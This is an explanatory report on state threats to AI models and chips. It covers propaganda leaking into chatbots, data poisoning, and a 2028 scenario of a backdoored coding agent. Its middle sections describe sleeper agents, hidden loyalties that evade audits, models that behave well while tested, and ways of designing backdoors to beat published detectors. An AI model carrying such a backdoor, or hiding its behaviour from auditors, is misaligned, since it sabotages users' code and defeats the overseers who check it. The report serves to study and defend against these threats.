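Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but left about two-thirds of planted false claims meaningfully intact. This gives some support to the worry about propaganda, because ordinary-looking falsehoods may be more likely than a crude backdoor to reach a model, even if post-training later weakens their effect.

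### How often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims

Most of the alarm about Pravda comes from tests of finished chatbots. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the best-known test in March 2025. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and collected 450 responses. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of responses, debunked them in 48 per cent, and gave no answer in most of the rest. Fifty-six responses linked directly to Pravda articles.

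An academic study that August, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, found much lower rates. Across four chatbots, only 5 per cent of responses repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. References to Pravda sites appeared mainly when a question closely matched a claim that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void, and they think data voids explain the results better than a successful campaign to manipulate the models.

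The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reported an intermediate figure in October 2025. It put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, and about 18 per cent of the responses cited sources that it attributed to the Russian state. The share was just over a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions that asked for material to support a pro-Russian view.

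These percentages conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. NewsGuard counted how often chatbots repeated false stories, and it asked only about stories that Pravda was known to have spread. Of its three types of question, one assumed the story was true and another asked the chatbot to help promote it. That is a sensible way to test how a chatbot behaves under pressure, but the 33 per cent is not an estimate of how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda. ISD counted citations of Russian sources in general, including state media unconnected to Pravda, and a chatbot may cite a source in order to reject it. The academic figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see, although it comes from only four chatbots and a small set of questions.

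None of the three studies can show that Pravda has corrupted a model's training. Chatbots that search the web can repeat a claim they have just found, and a link to a recent Pravda article suggests that this is what happened. To tell whether a claim came from search or training, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without Pravda's articles, which only a developer could do. Until someone does, the evidence points more to a problem with search results than to a problem with the models' weights. A problem with search results is easier to fix, but a government can exploit it without waiting months for the next model.

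### China's warning about poisoned data

In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, publicly warned that false and biased text was contaminating AI training data, with possible consequences for financial markets, public order and medical advice. It cited research in which a model's harmful output rose by 11.2 per cent when false text made up 0.01 per cent of the training data, and by 7.2 per cent when it made up 0.001 per cent. The ministry also warned that models trained on poisoned data produce false text that later models may train on, and it called for closer supervision of data sources and regular cleaning of datasets.

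Like the experiments with biased models, these figures concern falsehoods that affect ordinary answers, not a backdoor activated by a trigger. The warning shows what Chinese officials fear, but it is not evidence that a foreign government has poisoned a Chinese model. The fear is reasonable because Chinese developers also train on text from the public web, so a planted page can reach a model in either country. A government that poisons the web to damage a rival's AI therefore risks damaging its own, unless it knows which pages to leave out.

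## Finding a model that secretly serves another government

A government that poisons a rival's model gains nothing if the developer discovers the tampering before release. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, Chinese intelligence makes an American coding agent write flawed code for American projects. The scenario follows the operation from the first break-in to the final damage, so it is a good way to check how much of the threat is supported by evidence.

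### The 2028 scenario, step by step

| Step | What the attackers need | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the AI company | Login details of engineers who work on pre-training | A Chinese group's deceptive messages to OpenAI's staff, with no known success |
| Learn how the company filters its data | Months of unnoticed access | Ding's year of copying other secrets at Google |
| Plant files in public code repositories | Text that the company collects and its filters pass | Simulations with saved web pages, in which little planted text got through |
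| Teach the model to write flaws | Enough poison for a complicated behaviour | Backdoors in laboratory models |
| Pass the company's tests | A trigger that testers do not set off | Small laboratory agents that behaved normally without the trigger |
| Exploit the flaws | A way to find them before defenders do | None |

The early steps are ordinary espionage, and a major intelligence service could very likely manage them against some AI company. The fourth step is the most doubtful. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws into code when it gave 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recounts that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But those researchers controlled the training. Hu and colleagues came closer to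 the scenario with a backdoor that began in pre-training, though it produced only one fixed command. Nobody has publicly used text planted on the web to teach a frontier model to write many different subtle flaws and to do so only in American projects.

Choosing a trigger is also difficult. The company in the scenario is American, so its engineers would probably set off the backdoor while using the agent on their own code. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a narrower trigger, such as a phrase that spies inside a target organisation add to its files. That would be easier to hide, but the attackers would again need someone inside each target, which corrupting a coding agent was supposed to avoid. They could instead make the agent wait for a second cue, such as a company's name, but then they would have to choose their targets before training.

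The scenario's ending is conjecture. The attackers keep the flaws rare enough to pass for the usual mistakes in AI-written code, yet the flaws give them access to banks, military systems and critical infrastructure. This is possible because one flaw in the right place can be enough, but rarer flaws would generally give access to fewer systems. Other people would also be looking for the flaws, including security researchers who would report what they found.

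The premise that AI will write about 95 per cent of new code at top American technology companies is easier to accept. Banerjee and Aarne cite company figures of 25 to 30 per cent, and the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, who said AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025.

### From bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne rank ideological bias as the least worrying form of subversion. A model with a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party will show it whenever someone asks about relevant subjects, so an evaluator can ask many times and measure the slant. Agreeing on a neutral answer is harder, and so is removing a bias that the model learned from trillions of tokens.

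An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger for a model's backdoor is very unlikely to find it by guessing. If the trigger is a phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possibilities. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years.

Banerjee and Aarne put sophisticated secret loyalties last, since there may be no trigger phrase to find. A model that schemed for a foreign government could detect when it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. They say that an attacker might plant a loyalty with the same poison as a backdoor, and that the difference is how capable the model is. If so, text that has a crude effect on one model could have a subtler effect on a more capable successor, though they offer no experiment that shows this.

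It is debatable whether a broad secret loyalty is harder to find than a narrow backdoor. A model that acts for its sponsor in many situations gives observers many chances to catch it, whereas a narrow backdoor may never activate while they are watching. The loyalty is harder to find only if the model can reliably tell when it is being watched.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, less likely than states. The threat of prosecution deters insiders, but they know where the monitoring is weak. Junior engineers handle the data and weights directly, while executives can override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence an internal review.

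Forethought's main worry about executives is that one might make a powerful model serve his or her own interests. It cites the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, which show that companies can hide serious misconduct but are not evidence about tampering with AI. An executive's powers would be just as useful to a foreign government that had recruited or blackmailed the executive, so Forethought recommends that controls on access to the training process apply to executives too.

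### Data records and signed checkpoints

Defenders can begin by recording where the training data came from. Banerjee and Aarne propose keeping the address and collection time of each web page, the name of the model that wrote any machine-generated text, and a log of every later change to the data. A developer cannot detect a poisoned file from these records, but once someone has found one, the developer can use the records to look for other files from the same source and work out which models trained on those files.

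An attacker could also swap the finished model for a poisoned copy. A checksum alone may not reveal the swap, because an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the checksum. To make a replaced checksum detectable, the developer can sign the original with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce a new one. Banerjee and Aarne propose signing checkpoints throughout development and periodically comparing the model that customers use with the approved version. They would also require several people to authorise each release, so that no employee could release a substitute alone.

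Comparing a model's weights with a fixed version works well once the model is finished, because the weights stay the same. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. The developer could save the weights at every step, but a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes. An auditor would need even more data to replay the run. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into records that take less storage and into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

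A valid signature shows only that the developer approved the model. In the 2028 scenario, the developer itself trains the poisoned agent, so it would sign the agent in good faith and every later check against that signature would pass.

### Testing how a model behaves

To find sabotage that a developer has unknowingly trained into a model, auditors have to examine the model. Black-box auditors give it prompts and study its answers, while white-box auditors also look at its weights and internal calculations.

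Anthropic compared the two kinds of access in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit quirks in the automated system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for unconventional names in Python code, and then trained it to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three of them had its weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an article from the American think tank FAI, reports that only teams with this access found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, as is the case for most outside auditors, according to FAI. The exercise does not show how much the weights and the data each helped, and one team's failure is weak evidence for a general rule.

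In a simpler exercise in 2026, Anthropic asked a human auditor, working with an automated agent, to pick out three saboteurs from five models. The auditor classified all five correctly, which random labelling would achieve once in 32 attempts. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result shows only that an audit can catch undisguised sabotage. For harder tests, Anthropic has built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The models often disclosed these behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them further to do so less often, as a state presumably would.

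*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the experiment closest to political subversion. The researchers gave three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a hidden loyalty to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act in about 70 per cent of test conversations, but they almost never did so otherwise.

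Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and answers that the auditor began and the model finished. None of the techniques exposed the loyalty until the auditor knew which politician it favoured, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated it. Once the auditor knew the name, the best result for any of the three models was 17 per cent. Each technique produced only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, so a true rate of nearly 10 per cent could still give zero in 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), although without the name every technique scored zero on every model.

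An automated auditing agent did no better until the researchers told it both the name and the activating condition. Even then, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 40 per cent of audits after tampering, compared with 70 per cent before it. An auditor with no clean copy for comparison could easily flag an untampered model.

Suspecting particular governments would make the search easier. Forethought wants tests aimed at specific beneficiaries, and Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible beneficiary with each plausible condition under which the model might serve it. Testing 20 governments and 50 conditions, with 20 audits per pair, would take 20,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger think searching even a moderately broad range this way would cost too much, though a large developer might be able to afford a list this short. The search would still fail if the real condition was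 not on the list.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random samples from each dataset for how worrying they looked. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, seven samples got the worst rating, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, three samples got the worst rating, and one of them was poisoned. The two false alarms in each check amounted to roughly 2 per cent of the harmless samples. At that rate, a check of 100 million documents would raise about two million false alarms. The poisoned data was unusually easy to spot because it openly encouraged extreme acts, and subtly flawed code would look far less alarming. Other researchers have made poisoned data that escaped filters altogether.

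### TrojAI's tests of backdoor detectors

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop software that could tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The US standards institute NIST and other testers trained models of both kinds. Research teams then submitted detectors, which the testers ran on models the teams had not seen. The test rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024.

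The teams mainly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick, but it works best on small models and when the detector has clean and poisoned models to learn from. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge that it was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

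The testers scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a language-model round in 2024, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1, but every trigger in the backdoored models worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely and the worst fell to about 0.5.

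A detector can still work when the trigger is unreliable. In an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text, the median loss was less than 0.05. But the weakness matters for the 2028 scenario because the attackers deliberately keep the flaws rare.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models an unsolved problem. The models in that round had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, whereas a real attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The programme also left models above seven billion parameters largely untested. False alarms persisted because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as when an image classifier associates cows with grass.

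The programme's researchers also ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Banerjee and Aarne's claim about DeepSeek R1 is hard to reconcile with that, which is another reason to treat it as unproven. But the detectors are imperfect and could have missed a well-made backdoor.

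### Reading a model's internal activity

TrojAI's testers also studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for prompts that set off a backdoor (μ₁) and for prompts that did not (μ₀). They scored each new prompt by *a* · (μ₁ − μ₀), where *a* is the prompt's activations. A high score means the prompt resembles the ones that set off the backdoor. The best version of this method for each backdoor averaged 0.935 on the same measure as before, applied to prompts instead of models. The method did much better when the harmful response followed the trigger immediately (0.998) than when it could come at any later point (0.865).

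To calculate μ₁, however, the testers needed prompts that contained the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, has the same limit. It examined models that switched language after a trigger and separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but its researchers knew the triggers. Such methods are better for understanding a known backdoor than for discovering one.

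There is some evidence that a defender can detect a sleeper agent without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that researchers have detected when sleeper agents are about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99, even when they built the test from generic pairs of statements. The test may not work on a model that an attacker has trained to look normal inside.

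### Detectors published in 2026

Microsoft released a scanner in February that looks for a backdoor's trigger without knowing it in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the three regularities it relies on. A trigger draws an unusual share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs which parts of a prompt matter most. Backdoored models also tend to reproduce the text that poisoned them, and part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them, so it doesn't have to search every possible phrase.

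*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-response backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The scanner was less reliable on six models with a backdoor for insecure code, the kind in the 2028 scenario. It also needs the model's weights, so an outside buyer cannot use it if the developer keeps them private.

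The scanner works only if the model outputs some of its poisoned training data, which may not happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling stage, and the trigger was a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase, so the result does not contradict Microsoft's. But it suggests that an attacker could avoid the scanner by choosing a less specific trigger.

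A method from November searches a model's weights for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed the rule before testing it on new backdoors. In all 14 ordinary cases, the rule ranked a token from the trigger first in the whole vocabulary. The tests used two models, each with only about 350 million parameters. In eight further models, whose training penalised the signal that the rule looks for, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but other tokens scored higher overall. Khilar did not find a way to fix this.

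The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four of five tampered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A defender could therefore act on the "backdoored" label but could not use the scanner to confirm that a model was clean.

### Why a clean result is not proof

A clean result is more reassuring when the scanner is more likely to catch the backdoor in question. Suppose an inspector thinks the chance that a model has a backdoor is *p*, and the scanner catches a share *d* of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). If *p* is 10 per cent and *d* is 88 per cent, the detection rate in Microsoft's main test, the chance falls to about 1.3 per cent.

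That would be a large improvement, but the 88 per cent applies to backdoors that researchers planted for the test. A state can study published methods, try them on its own poisoned model and change the design until the model passes. Against such a backdoor, *d* might be close to zero, and the chance would stay near 10 per cent. Keeping the tests secret would help the defender, but it would also keep independent researchers from finding weaknesses in the tests.

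Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. When Anthropic trained its sleeper agents to resist prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Later researchers had more success removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, by training models to behave well even when their internal activity was disturbed. Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that defenders cannot be certain a model is free of backdoors after such training.

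Banerjee and Aarne therefore treat monitoring models in use as a further layer of defence. They also suggest buying models from several developers, so that one company's model can check the work of another's. This should help against the 2028 attack, which the spies tailor to one company's filters. It would help less if the poisoned files also got into the other developers' training data, which could happen because those developers collect code from many of the same public repositories.

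## China's suspicion of Nvidia chips

A government that buys chips from a rival has much the same problem as a developer checking a model for tampering, because an inspection that finds nothing does not prove that nothing is there. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. A hardware backdoor is a hidden way past a device's normal security controls, not a behaviour trained into a model. The CAC was concerned that outsiders could track the chips and switch them off.

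### The accusation and Nvidia's answer

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, making it weaker than its best chips to comply with American export controls. The US government halted sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then said in July that it would allow them again. The summons came about two weeks later (Fortune, 2025).

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave two grounds for summoning Nvidia over its H20 chips, in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The CAC cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace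 watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

The claim about tracking had some basis. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who designed chips during his career as a physicist, had told Reuters that much of the technology needed for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which suggests he did not think exported chips already had such a block.

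Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". These denials are compatible with what Foster said, because someone can work out a chip's location without taking control of it.

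Neither side's statements are enough to establish whether the accusation is true. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales to protect. The CAC's statement contained no technical findings, and the accusation also suited China's policy of getting its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. This supports the suspicion about tracking, but the devices were separate from the chips, and the shipments were not legal H20 sales. The United States could therefore track some hardware and openly intended to track more. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 has a remote off switch, or that Washington planned to use one against Chinese AI.

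### What happened to sales

Few Chinese orders followed, which Nvidia's finance chief blamed on geopolitics and Chinese competition. The company reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. American officials would review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Two months later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had still not sold any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top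 US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had confirmed an order after months of uncertainty from Beijing and was restarting production.

That order is hard to explain if Beijing firmly believed that Nvidia's chips contain an off switch. The H20 and H200 are both Hopper-generation chips, so a flaw built into one might well be in the other. Beijing may have decided it needed the computing power enough to accept the risk, or it may never have thought the risk was very large.

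### How to check where a chip is

An inspector can visit the data centre and count the chips, or the owner can sign a declaration that they are still there, but a ping is harder to fake. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits its distance from the server. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away.

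Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from it. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

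Congestion and indirect cables can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so a slow reply doesn't prove smuggling. A missing reply doesn't prove it either, because the chip may have failed or its owner may keep it offline for security. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could have another machine at the approved site answer in the chip's place.

Nvidia can already tell, to some extent, where its chips are. Its Fleet Intelligence software, launched in December 2025, estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program that sends readings to Nvidia but cannot change anything on the server. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software works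 with Hopper chips but confirms a chip's identity cryptographically only on the two later generations. Readings from an H20 or H200, which are both Hopper chips, should therefore be easier to fake.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software covered more than 100,000 chips by then, but that figure measures how widely customers use it, not how many diverted chips it would catch. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia also plans inspections after delivery but has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse to comply.

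### From a location check to an off switch

Unlike a location check, an off switch has to make a chip stop working. The simplest off switch would be a command sent over the internet, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip or filtering its traffic.

An expiring licence would be harder to avoid. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts it, would check for a licence signed by the manufacturer or a government, and the chip would not run without one. The hardware would have to reject altered firmware, and the chip would need a clock or counter that its owner could not turn back. Disconnecting the chip would then only prevent it from renewing its licence.

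With a 90-day licence, a smuggled chip could keep working for up to 90 days. A one-day licence would shorten that period, but an outage lasting more than a day at the licensing service could then shut down data centres whose operators had done nothing wrong.

Location checks could make it easier to add a licensing system that can stop a chip. Both need firmware that the owner can't easily alter and a secret key in each chip, and both work best when the chip regularly contacts an outside server. A manufacturer that had built these features for tracking could later require a chip to pass a location check before its licence is renewed. If the existing hardware could enforce the rule, a firmware update might be enough. China's concern about tracking is therefore reasonable, even though tracking alone cannot stop a chip.

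Foster wants to take both steps. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת* describes the check as a condition for running the chip at all.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill before Congress in 2026, was narrower. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced chips it covers when companies export or transfer them abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has diverted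 a chip to a prohibited destination, as far as practicable with techniques feasible at the time.

Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a ping, a company's declaration or an inspection. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and Commerce would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill does not require an off switch, but a press report relayed in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the original version left open the possibility of one, and the planned study could do the same.

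Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back for the visit, so surprise inspections would work better. Commerce could fix this in its rules without Congress changing the bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Foster cosponsors the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that at least a rough location check is feasible.

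In November the Senate was considering whether to add the bill and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence act. The bill had support from both parties but was still not law in early December, when The Korea Times published *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

### Whether built-in controls make chips safer

Supporters of chip tracking argue that export controls achieve little if nobody knows where chips go after they are sold. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to the Senate in December that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he denied that Nvidia had knowingly allowed it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared chips to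 parcels: "Amazon can tell you where a package is at any given moment."

According to Ynet, a study that September by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that pings were the cheapest and most effective option. But a ping reveals smuggling only after it has happened, and the new owner can keep using the chip, which is the best argument for Foster's licences. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that known diversion was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had. If so, even a perfect control would do little to slow Chinese AI, though known cases are a poor guide to how much smuggling goes undetected.

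Reber objects that a built-in control gives attackers a single point to target. Nvidia's chips run American data centres as well as medical scanners and air-traffic systems. An intruder who stole the key for signing licences might be able to keep smuggled chips running. One who took over the licensing service could refuse renewals and stop many legitimate chips at once, which would be a very effective way to sabotage American AI. The service would need defences at least as good as those for model weights.

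Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted phone calls but left the authorities a way to listen. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the authorities that access. The example fits Reber's argument imperfectly, because Blaze's method let users escape the control but did not let a stranger seize it. It suggests instead that skilled smugglers might disable an off switch while honest customers remained exposed.

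The objection is much weaker against location checks. An intruder in a system that only received pings could learn or falsify the chips' locations but could not shut the chips down. A list of locations might still help someone choose what to bomb, although the largest AI sites are already easy to find. Requiring location checks while forbidding remote shutdown would avoid the worst of the risk, but foreign buyers would have to trust the US government not to change the rule later.

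### Chinese-made power equipment

Western governments have a similar fear about Chinese-made equipment in the power grids that supply their data centres. Much of the concern is about inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that grids use. Manufacturers often connect inverters to the internet for maintenance, and owners use firewalls to limit what outsiders can do.

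Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had taken some Chinese inverters apart and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. They also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A hidden radio could let someone send commands that bypass the owner's firewall. But the report relied on two unnamed people, who did not name the manufacturers, and Reuters could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. The US Energy Department told Reuters that undocumented functions might not be malicious. For example, a manufacturer could have used a standard part with an extra radio.

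The same report has better evidence of what remote access can do. In November 2024 someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. The incident shows that some inverters can be switched off from abroad, but not that the Chinese government was involved or meant to attack a power grid.

An earlier suspicion about electrical transformers is still unresolved. In 2019 American officials took a large Chinese-made transformer that was bound for a Colorado substation and sent it to Sandia National Laboratories for examination. They did not publish their findings, so the episode is evidence of their concern but not of a backdoor.

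None of these cases involved an attack on a data centre. Losing many inverters at once could destabilise a grid, but large data centres have batteries and generators for short interruptions. Damage to a transformer would be more serious because a replacement can take years to arrive.

Lithuania has dealt with the risk by limiting access instead of banning the equipment. In November 2024 its parliament voted to stop Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. China could similarly keep Nvidia's chips on closed networks, which would block a shutdown command sent over the internet. This would not stop a chip from shutting down when a licence expired, or from receiving a command through a hidden radio if its server contained one.

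### Dependence without a backdoor

A supplier can also put pressure on a rival by refusing to sell. The US government did this with the H20 in April 2025, using an export rule rather than anything hidden in the chip. The report on data centre security that TIME obtained warned that China could likewise delay the generators and transformers that American data centres need for repairs. Buying from several countries or manufacturing at home reduces this dependence, but Chinese developers would have to accept weaker chips in the meantime, and American developers might wait longer for power. Refusing to sell mainly slows a rival's growth. Chips already installed in China would keep running after a ban, whereas a working off switch could stop them.

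## A security standard meant to stop the most capable states

Even if a developer makes sure nobody can switch off its chips, a state can attack it in other ways. An assessor judging whether the developer could withstand a state has to compare all its defences with everything the state could use against them. RAND's 2024 report on model weights offered a scale for this, from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. In March 2026 a group of security specialists published a draft standard for SL5, which is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

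### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. With their help, RAND defined its five classes of attacking operation, from amateur attempts to top-priority state operations. It then sorted its 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed login details
- breaking the access controls
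- going round the access controls
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- eavesdropping and other unusual ways of reaching data
- physical entry
- compromised suppliers
- human intelligence work

RAND included an attack method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but RAND relied on it for only a few of the most advanced methods. Some of the others are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

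The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a measure | Independent layers of defence |
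|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff log in with more than a password | Not specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store | 4 |
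| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network | 8 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A developer cannot make up for a gap in one area with extra strength in another, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, guards at the main data centre cannot protect a spare copy of the weights left on a poorly protected server elsewhere.

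SL3 is already demanding for an ordinary company. It calls for the developer to set up decoys that expose intruders, frequently compare its systems with a known good configuration, and have an elite outside team attack those systems with access to their design and code. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so the developer may have to change how its data centres work. RAND calls these lists benchmarks and does not claim they are a complete standard.

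RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely thwart" most of the operations it faces, but for SL5, the highest level, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. Even stopping most operations may not be enough if there are many. If a developer had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, and states made 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts are not independent, because a developer that catches one can prepare for the next, but an attacker needs only one undetected success.

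### Whether anything stops a top-priority operation

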